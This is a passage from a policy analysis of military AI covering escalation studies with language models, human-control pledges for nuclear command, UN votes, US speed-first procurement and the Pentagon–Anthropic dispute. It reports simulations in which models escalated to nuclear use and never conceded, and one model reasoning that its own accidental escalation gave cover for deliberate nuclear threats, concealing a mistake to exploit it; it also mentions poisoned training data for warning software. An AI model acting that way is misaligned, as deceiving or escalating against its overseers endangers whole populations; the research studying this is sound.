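| United Kingdom | AI strategy, 2022 | Machine speed, accidents, less human involvement, disinformation, AI in strategic systems | No country; haste in fielding |
| China | Arms control white paper, 2025 | AI as a strain on strategic stability; miscalculation in cyberspace | "A certain country" |
| France | *Revue nationale stratégique*, 2025 | Deliberate escalation and nuclear intimidation | Russia |
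| NATO | AI strategy, 2021 | Faster threats | No country |
| United States | AI strategy, January 2026 | None of the five routes | No one |

The American documents do not mention losing the time for diplomacy, which is some evidence that the department is not worried about it. The weapons directive probably wouldn't discuss crises in any case, but a worried department might well have added a sentence to the January strategy. The concern could still appear in the classified annex.

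These routes would probably matter most in combination. In a study for the US Air Force, RAND concluded that single technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence but seldom cause it, and that the risk is greatest when several of them aggravate older sources of conflict. A lost drone in the strait is a minor problem on its own, but it is much worse if the other side's software reports it as the start of an attack when automatic defences are already switched on.

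### A war game with human players

No one has data on real crises between two forces that use many autonomous systems, so researchers use war games. RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, draws on a war game about a conventional conflict with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

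The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This is a problem for the standards of human control, which treat the level of autonomy as a matter of safety and law. In the game, players could also use it as a threat, showing commitment by leaving more to the machines, as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window.

Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because killing a crew makes retaliation more likely. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Because this was one exploratory game, it shows that fast systems can produce unwanted escalation but not how often they would.

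### Language models in command

Later researchers replaced the players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations and had one model run all of them. Each game started with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, while another model described the consequences.

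All five models in the study escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario began calmly. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models date from 2023 and are now outdated, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

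*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested how a model's settings and instructions affect escalation. It reran the calm scenario ten times for each of several settings, using a small model with little safety training. The escalation score gave negative points for peace talks and 60 for a nuclear attack. Nations averaged 6.37 with the original settings, 3.33 when the model's choices were made less random, and 2.76 when the model was instead told to write down ways to reduce risk before acting. With that instruction there were no nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten original games.

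Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that the early findings depended partly on careless instructions. It is also worrying, because if adding fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, an equally short instruction from impatient commanders might increase it. They tested only one model, every setting still led to some escalation, and the score did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims.

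That last gap matters because a side that avoids escalation can lose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 generally held back and lost all four games against the other models. Its opponents learned that they could pressure it. A staff that instructs its software to avoid escalation in every case may get advice that a bolder rival can exploit.

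In 12 of Payne's 21 games, the crisis had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in about one game in six. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight against the other models. A tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious. But Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

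At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

Payne also tested accidental escalation directly. The program had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a harsher one, and only that model knew it was a mistake. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out wars began when an accident replaced a lesser nuclear step that GPT-5.2 had chosen. In one game, a model reasoned that its own accident gave it cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since the opponent would think both were part of a plan. An accident can therefore lead to further escalation even when the side that caused it knows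 the truth, because exploiting the mistake may look more useful than admitting it.

The accident rule could only make moves harsher, so it pushed every game toward escalation. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and conditions for victory. Every game ended with a winner, so a leader who gave up territory to avoid a war could lose, whereas real leaders can accept a draw. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

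The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models did not play against an opponent. Each model answered every scenario five times in each of several versions that varied the country and the wording, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

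GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, and one nuclear turn was enough to count. The setting probably explains the rest. Payne's games had an opponent who struck back, a record of earlier bluffs and a prize for winning, and Jensen and colleagues' benchmark had none of these. Neither figure shows how often the model would choose nuclear use in other settings, so a ministry that wants to know how it would behave in its own headquarters would have to test it there.

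### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Armed forces are far more likely to use a model as an adviser than as a commander. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that even in war games, AI has mainly helped with analysis and recommendations. Payne's games had no person who could reject a bad recommendation, so simulations between models probably overstate the danger of an adviser whose users are experienced and have time to think.

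The advice a model gives may depend on chance. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and cannot tell that a second try might have produced the opposite. Asking several times would easily reveal the problem, but few people in a crisis would think to do it.

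The models' advice also varied by country, with nuclear options recommended in about 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This may reflect the countries' different doctrines rather than bias. A quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

The options a model is given also matter. In the benchmark, a model could not suggest a private message to the rival or ask for more information. When the researchers reran a sample of the questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, often to combine diplomacy with pressure. Concessions were available in Payne's games, but no model chose one. A model that never proposes a concession is dangerous as an adviser because an officer reading its suggested courses of action may not notice the omission.

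Few studies compare models with people. Payne cites an earlier US–China war game in which models were more aggressive than national security experts, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since generals have recommended terrible things without AI. But human advisers tend to disagree with each other. If forty headquarters consult the same model, they may all get advice that leans the same way, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

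None of these simulations measures whether a model's advice changes what people decide, which is the step that matters most. Rivera and colleagues worry that people overloaded with information will come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge. To test this, researchers could put several hundred officers through the same crisis, give half of them a model, and compare how far each group escalated. They could then give some officers a model with a known tendency to escalate and see how many resisted its advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together. Until someone does, the simulations are better evidence about the software than about the staffs that use it.

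### How AI could calm a crisis

The British ministry also makes the opposite argument, that AI could improve strategic stability through more complex modelling and better-informed decisions that reduce miscalculation. It offers no evidence, but the argument is stronger than its two-line treatment suggests.

Suppose 30 aircraft leave a rival's base and leaders have 20 minutes to respond. If analysts need 15 minutes to compare the flight with past exercises, the leaders have five minutes left to decide. Software that does the comparison in one minute leaves them 19. It could also check thousands of images for things an attacker would need, such as fuel trucks, ammunition and field hospitals, and show that none of them have moved. Many past crises were frightening because leaders did not know what the other side was doing, and better analysis can reduce that uncertainty. Esprit défense similarly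 presents early warning as one way French forces could keep escalation under control.

A model could also play the rival. Before moving a fleet, a government could ask it for ten ways the other side might misread the move. A model's unstable answers make it a poor judge, but they would do little harm here because the aim is to find possibilities that staff had overlooked. Elbaum and Panter got their best results from roughly this kind of instruction.

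Whether the software calms a crisis depends on who gets the 14 minutes it saves. Leaders can use the time to telephone the other capital, but if commanders use it to launch 14 minutes earlier, the software makes the crisis worse.

Better information about a country's forces can also frighten that country. Software that confirmed every morning that China's mobile missile launchers were still in their garrisons would reassure US officials. But it would have to locate the launchers to do this, which would give China good reason to move them.

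## Human control of nuclear weapons

China, the United States, Britain and France have each stated that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agree more closely on this than on any other question about military AI. NATO owns no nuclear weapons, so these commitments come from individual countries. The wording of the commitments differs in ways that would matter if a country received warning of an attack.

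### What each government has promised

The US Department of Defense promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "In the loop" means that the process cannot continue until a person acts.

Britain, France and the United States had made nearly the same promise that summer in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises them, China and Russia as nuclear powers. They pledged human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, as quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association (Kimball 2026). The UK Ministry of Defence also promised in its 2022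 AI strategy to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems use.

The word "informing" adds the strictest requirement in these texts, because it extends the promise of human control to the reports a president reads before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The word "critical" weakens that promise, since each government judges for itself which actions are critical. None of these statements is enforceable, and a new government could drop any of them.

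The State Department used the same sentence in its first version of a 2023 political declaration on military AI, then removed it from the published text. The Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, but the published text no longer covers nuclear weapons. In 2024 Congress put the principle into law, making it US policy that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The statute covers only how those decisions are carried out, not the information behind them.

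The present administration repeated the promise in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, which Kimball also quotes. The report commits to keeping a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". Read strictly, the 2022 wording requires a person at every critical action, while a single analyst somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 wording. The omission may only have been meant to shorten a familiar sentence.

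China's clearest commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Peru. Each government published an account saying that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders signed no agreement and defined no terms, and the accounts do not mention human control over how that decision is informed or carried out. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the statement a valuable first step. It remains the only such statement that China has made with another nuclear power.

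### The votes at the United Nations

Both formulas reappear in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution credits the 2022 wording to Britain and France alone, although the United States had signed the same paper. The drafters may have been unsure whether the Trump administration still supported the wording.

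In the nonbinding resolution, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges the nuclear powers to publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" that control, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry it out. It also puts the subject on its 2026 agenda.

The UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among the opponents. China abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the Singapore institute RSIS.

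| Government | Furthest-reaching promise | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| France | The same as Britain | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |

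Three of these governments thus voted against a principle they had already announced, explaining that the text neglected the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The objection has some merit, and Switzerland, which voted in favour, made a similar point in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But the resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command, so a government that wanted the benefits could have accepted it. The request for published doctrines was probably harder to accept, because explaining how people control the system also reveals how the system works. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico, the main sponsor, had given up much of its ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear powers still did not support the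 text.

The United States had broader objections than Britain and France, which objected only to the nuclear resolution. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed it, while Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier but now feared a "global governance regime" for AI.

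On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the meeting, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

### China's white paper

China's State Council Information Office published its arms control white paper four days before the Assembly's vote. The paper covers nuclear policy and military AI in separate passages. Neither passage mentions the other's subject, and neither repeats Xi's 2024 affirmation that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

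The office describes nuclear command as "highly centralized under a streamlined and efficient process", with units carrying out the orders of the Central Military Commission. This implies that no missile brigade is supposed to launch on its own initiative. The description covers who gives the order, but not how the commission would learn of an attack or whether software would draft its options. The office also writes that China is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, the parts of a nuclear force where militaries are most tempted to use fast software.

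In the AI passage, the office wants "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This may include nuclear missiles, but "relevant" leaves that open. The office does not mention the 2024 affirmation, though this does not show that China has abandoned it. The omission is mildly surprising, because the office lists other joint statements with nuclear powers, including a 1998 declaration with the United States that neither would target the other. Perhaps Beijing did not want to credit an understanding with a country it blames elsewhere in the paper, or perhaps different officials wrote the two passages.

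China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. A government that retaliates only after a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory does not need to rely on warnings. Better early warning and rapid response would allow China to launch while the other side's missiles were still in flight, though the office does not say that China plans to. If the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping their promise.

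### From a warning to a launch order

This hypothetical case uses the American arrangements, which are the best known. A missile fired from Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. One night, the American warning system reports five launches.

Satellites detect missile launches by the heat of rocket engines, and software could learn to tell a missile from a forest fire. But there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software on test launches and simulations. RSIS warns that good results in simulation may not carry over to real operations, and that an enemy could poison the training data. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles when sunlight reflected off high clouds, a condition its designers had not prepared for.

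Fusion combines reports from different sensors, and its value depends on the sensors making separate mistakes. Suppose satellites and radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that one AI model interprets both, and that when it misreads the satellite data, it also misreads the radar data half the time. A false alarm that both sensors appear to confirm would then occur once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years, and the president would still hear that two independent systems agreed.

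Officers then assess whether the attack is real. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning as a false alarm. He knew the satellite system was new, he had no confirmation from ground radar, and he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. An officer today might receive a single estimate, such as a 97% probability of attack, that combined the radar data and the intelligence reports. The officer would then have fewer independent facts to check it against. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that such a combined picture may give leaders false confidence.

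Software could also draw up possible responses to an attack in progress, which Kimball describes as "adaptive targeting". If the program ranks options by how many enemy missiles they destroy, waiting ten minutes for more radar data will come last because it destroys none, and a tired president may never see that option.

The president then decides alone, within minutes. Every pledge covers this decision, but software could produce the warning, the estimate and the menu of options without breaking any of them.

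The last step is sending the order to the crews. Software could route it around damaged networks or block hackers, and Scharre and Depp say work on AI in nuclear command continues in areas such as cybersecurity. The danger is a false, altered or lost order. According to Kimball, the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and he fears that faulty settings in software meant mainly for conventional forces could lead to accidental nuclear use. A cyberattack on conventional networks might also look like an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal.

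| Step | Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | US, British and French wording, 2022 | Resolution 80/23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and fusion | Not covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered if early warning counts as part of command |
| Assessment | Not covered | Covered as "informing" | Covered |
| Options | Not covered | Covered as "informing" | Covered |
| Decision | Covered | Covered | Covered |
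| Transmission | Unclear | Covered as "executing" | Covered |

Even the wider wording requires a person to be involved in informing the president without setting a standard for what that person must do. An officer who forwards the 97% estimate without checking it would meet this requirement. The officer who approves 80 targets an hour presents a similar problem, but a mistaken nuclear launch can't be corrected by a later decision.

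In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan writes that AI's effect on any single part of the command system may differ little from that of older technology, but that several failures together could be catastrophic. He argues that exercises are essential but insufficient, because no simulation can reproduce the whole system in a real crisis.

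AI could still be useful in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* that faster analysis could give leaders more time here too. A model might have recognised the 1983 alarm, caused by sunlight, as false sooner than a tired officer could. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for using AI in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that people still make the critical judgments.

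Public evidence of how widely AI is used in American nuclear operations is mixed. Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission. Three months later, Scharre and Depp wrote that the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations lower priority than other uses of AI. Both statements can be right, since much of the command's work is ordinary analysis unrelated to launch decisions.

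### Turning the principle into checks

In 2026, most reformers started from the view that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn this principle into operational safeguards. Kimball's July proposals are the most concrete.

He wants "firebreaks", automatic barriers that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. Warning algorithms, for example, would have no physical connection to the systems that authorise a launch. This would stop a software fault from causing a launch by itself, and an engineer could inspect the separation. But the separation would not help in the case of the five missiles, because the false report would reach the launch system through the president, who believed it.

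Kimball also wants governments to keep AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or drawing up options during a nuclear conflict, so that people decide which options are available. Compliance would be much harder to verify, because a planner could copy a computer's suggestion into a plan by hand.

He also proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds a call for independent audits and urges Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risk and AI at their September summit in Washington. Rivals would have trouble checking each other's reports, and FAS notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control of one another's weapons. Satellites can detect missile silos but not the software that warning officers use. National auditors could do more by feeding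 false warnings into exercises without notice and recording how often officers rejected them.

Kimball's proposal to abandon plans for prompt retaliation would probably help most. Leaders who do not have to respond within half an hour can wait for radar confirmation, or even for the first impact. Britain could do this most easily, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines that should survive an attack on the country. The United States, Russia and China would give up more, because they keep many missiles in silos that an enemy could destroy. They have shown no public interest in abandoning these plans.

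### Does the pledge cost anything?

Sceptics answer that governments give up nothing by promising not to automate launches, because none wanted to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this case most fully. It argues that leaders have good reasons to keep the decision themselves, and that the real danger is AI making people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. An article in War on the Rocks agrees that preventing a rogue AI from seizing the arsenal does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) connects the Biden–Xi understanding with the fear of "killer robots" in nuclear war, the fear sceptics find least realistic.

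The sceptics are mostly right about present intentions, but automating nuclear launch has tempted some people before. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. In 2019, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response of its own, because new missiles were shortening the time a president would have to decide. States give up nothing today by promising to keep humans in control, but if warning times shrink further, that promise could require a sacrifice and be much harder to obtain.

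The votes also support the sceptics. All four governments accepted human control of the final decision, which probably required no change to their forces. None voted for a resolution that asked them to explain how they control the rest of the system. The American, British and French promise about "informing" is the exception, because keeping it would take real work. Correll's staff would have to list every report that could lead a president towards nuclear use and decide which ones a person must check against the raw data.

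## Falling behind as a risk, and who may accept the others

China, the United States, Britain and France all accept a slower decision on nuclear launch so that a person can make it. For most other military tasks, these governments and NATO treat slowness as a danger, and several also worry about depending on another country or a single company. Someone therefore has to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of accidents or lost control. The governments differ in how they weigh these risks, and even more in how clearly they say who decides.

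### Speed as an order

In the AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary Hegseth made a single judgment for the whole Department of War, ranking "the risks of not moving fast enough" above those of "imperfect alignment". Whichever sense of "alignment" he meant, the ranking implies that doubts about a system should not normally delay it. He calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and sets procedures based on that view.

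Suppliers must deliver new models fast enough for the department to field them within 30 days of public release. Hegseth makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that wanted four months to test a model for military use could lose the contract to one that didn't. The 30 days may also have to cover a full evaluation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this process for Anthropic's models. Each new model completely replaces the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it in operations.

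Contracts for AI services had to include wording by 8 July that allows "any lawful use", so a supplier may not forbid anything the law permits. An autonomous weapon that skipped the senior review in Directive 3000.09 could still be lawful, because the directive is not a statute. The clause therefore removes the supplier's limits on lawful use and leaves the department's own, which the department can change. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial AI, and suggests that some companies may need a separate product for the military.

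Hegseth put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of setting up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements each month. Three days after signing the strategy, he said in a speech at SpaceX that barriers in testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. By this wording a slow test is itself a risk, though engineers usually think of testing as a way to reduce risk. Hegseth added that his barrier-removal team can take problems to the deputy secretary, who can also waive the senior review of autonomous weapons.

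The incentives also favor speed. Officials report deployment speed every month, the department ranks projects "by speed and impact", and measures of use and impact largely decide future funding. An exercise without meaningful AI faces a budget review, and an office that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth's public memorandum does not require comparable reporting of accidents or near misses.

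### Lateness and dependence elsewhere

The UK Ministry of Defence also wants to move quickly, but it argues that safety helps it do so. Its 2022 policy paper promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and compares AI to electricity, noting that nobody planning a warship begins by asking whether electricity is responsible. The ministry prefers good processes to "early self-imposed limitations", which it expects to go out of date, and suggests that not using AI might be unethical in some cases. But it warns that ignoring the risks could lose it public consent and the trust of allies and companies, which would slow it down. Hegseth's memorandum contains no such argument. The British view is more convincing where people can refuse to use a system, since an officer who distrusts a targeting program may ignore it.

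China's State Council Information Office described falling behind as a danger in its defense white paper, six years before it promised to stay out of an AI arms race. It wrote that China's armed forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and faced "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap", and it called for more modernisation in response. The two positions are consistent if racing means seeking superiority and modernising means catching up. Rivals cannot easily see the difference, because a country that is catching up buys much the same drones and computers as one seeking superiority. Hegseth writes of building on an American lead, which gives Beijing a reason to hurry.

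NATO's members are adopting AI at different speeds, and an ally that adopts it late may be unable to exchange data with the others in battle. The alliance's 2021 strategy therefore combines faster adoption with common standards. A shared certificate could also save time if all 32 governments accepted one set of tests instead of repeating them. NATO can buy quickly too. In March 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out what it needed. The purchase made the headquarters of a mostly European alliance more dependent on an American supplier.

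France worries most about that kind of dependence. The 2019 task force listed preserving a core of sovereignty among its principles, along with freedom of action and the ability to work with allies. In 2024, the armed forces ministry set up its own agency for defence AI. Sovereignty can conflict with speed, because a ministry that insists on technology its own country controls may have to wait for it or accept something weaker. French leaders evidently think some delay is acceptable. A late system is a disadvantage in wartime, but a foreign government could withhold an imported one altogether.

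Britain addresses dependence on foreign AI through assurance requirements. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, when the ministry uses AI developed in another country, a named senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. This is hard to do if the foreign developer will not disclose its training data.

The United States responds by trying to make suppliers replaceable. Hegseth orders program managers to buy systems built from modules, with enough documentation for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help. This protects the department against a supplier that raises its prices or goes bankrupt. It helps less if only two or three companies can build a good enough model.

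### The case for speed

The best argument for Hegseth's rule is that delay causes deaths that nobody counts. When a new weapon hits the wrong target, investigators write a report and somebody may lose a job, whereas nobody blames the office that wanted three more months of tests when drones kill soldiers whom an unfinished defence system could have protected. Officials therefore have an incentive to move too slowly, and an order that favours speed may only correct this. Early use also reveals faults that test ranges would miss, and the older equipment that stays in service during the tests has faults too.

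Suppose a drone defence would save four soldiers a month, so 12 would die if it were delayed for three more months of testing. There is a one-in-ten chance that it has a flaw that would kill 30 people before anyone noticed, and the tests would certainly find it. On average the tests would save three lives, fewer than the 12 lost to the delay, so the army should field the system now.

The result is different for targeting software that also saves four soldiers a month but might have a flaw that would lead to strikes killing 500 civilians. Testing would still lose 12 lives, but it would now save 50 on average. If the tests had only a 20% chance of finding the flaw, they would save 10 on average, and it would be better to skip them or find better ones.

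The best reply to Hegseth is that he gives one answer for all systems. Whether delay is the greater risk depends on how bad a system's worst plausible failure is and how good its tests are. The senior review singles out autonomous weapons for more care, but it does not cover targeting software that leaves the final choice to a person.

Speed also gives less of an advantage when both sides hurry. If two rivals both skip three months of tests, neither gets ahead and both end up with less reliable weapons. But a general who expects the other side to skip the tests anyway may still fear falling behind by running them.

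### Who may accept a risk

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed boat to patrol a marked area of sea and attack fast craft that its software classifies as hostile. Someone has to accept the risk that it will sink a fishing boat.

In Britain, the project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start and another whenever its risks change materially. The impact and likelihood of a failure together give a rating of minor, moderate, major, severe or critical, on the assumption that the safeguards work. The rating fixes who approves:

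- Minor or moderate: the command or other large organisation that holds the budget, which may delegate the decision.
- Major: a central body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee.
- Severe or critical: the second permanent secretary, a top civil servant who is responsible for AI policy, or exceptionally a minister.

Sinking a fishing boat with its crew is a very serious failure, so any argument over the project's rating would be about how likely that was. If the team could show that the system's fixed area and its recogniser made such a mistake very unlikely, the project might be rated major, and the second permanent secretary would not have to approve it. The ministry gives special attention to AI that uses physical force, and a project with a high enough risk must also go to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit. JSP 936 leaves the detailed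 assessment framework to a second part, so a reader of the public rules can't work out which rating the project would get.

A great strength of the British system is that a program's cost does not determine who reviews it, so even a cheap program can go to a minister if its ethical risk is high. Each large organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that the risks of trading ethics against military need are identified and managed. When the boat passes from its developers to the fleet, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's executive board gives the second permanent secretary a statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

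In the United States, who must approve the boat depends on what it does. Because it picks its own targets, Directive 3000.09 treats it as an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. No rating could move the decision down to the Navy, so the level of approval is harder to lower than in Britain. But the deputy secretary can waive the review altogether.

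The research and engineering chief helps decide whether an autonomous weapon should enter development, oversees minimum thresholds for its reliability, and is responsible for the board that removes barriers to fielding AI. One person can do all three honestly, but will be under pressure to treat a disputed reliability threshold as a barrier to remove.

Each member state decides what its own navy may use, so NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board would not approve or reject the boat. A NATO certificate could still matter, because an allied commander might refuse to sail next to a boat without one.

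France publishes no equivalent of the British ratings. The minister is responsible for the ministry's major weapons programmes and can draw on the procurement agency's tests and the Defence Ethics Committee's advice. France has ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons. France's public texts do not show which official may accept a remaining risk of hitting a fishing boat, or who could overrule an engineer who objected.

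China joined the same protocol in 1983, so it must also review new weapons. State media reported in 2022 that Xi Jinping had issued regulations on testing and evaluating military equipment, but published only a summary. China has not made public who in its armed forces would approve the boat, whether AI raises the level of approval required, or whether anyone can waive a failed test in an emergency.

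| Issuer | What sets the level of approval | Who accepts the risk of the boat | Known way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Impact and likelihood, with safeguards working | A central committee or the second permanent secretary, depending on the rating | A lower rating; a plan to comply later |
| United States | Whether the weapon picks its own targets | Three senior officials, twice | Waiver by the deputy secretary |
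| NATO | Each member's own rules | The member state | Not applicable |
| France | Not public | Ultimately the minister | Not public |
| China | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The company that made the model has no say in any of these procedures. The American dispute with Anthropic began when the company insisted on two limits of its own.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under contract terms that always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Pentagon had not regarded the terms as a security problem, and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

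In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

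On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology more than an hour before the deadline. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had written the four-page memorandum on the risk, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

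Michael's best point was about the chain of command. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a meeting in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander should have to phone a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation, and voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. Anthropic's best point was that a company may decline to sell a product for a job it believes the product can't do safely. The department could buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said it had many other vendors. Tests could show whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, but not who should decide what it is used for.

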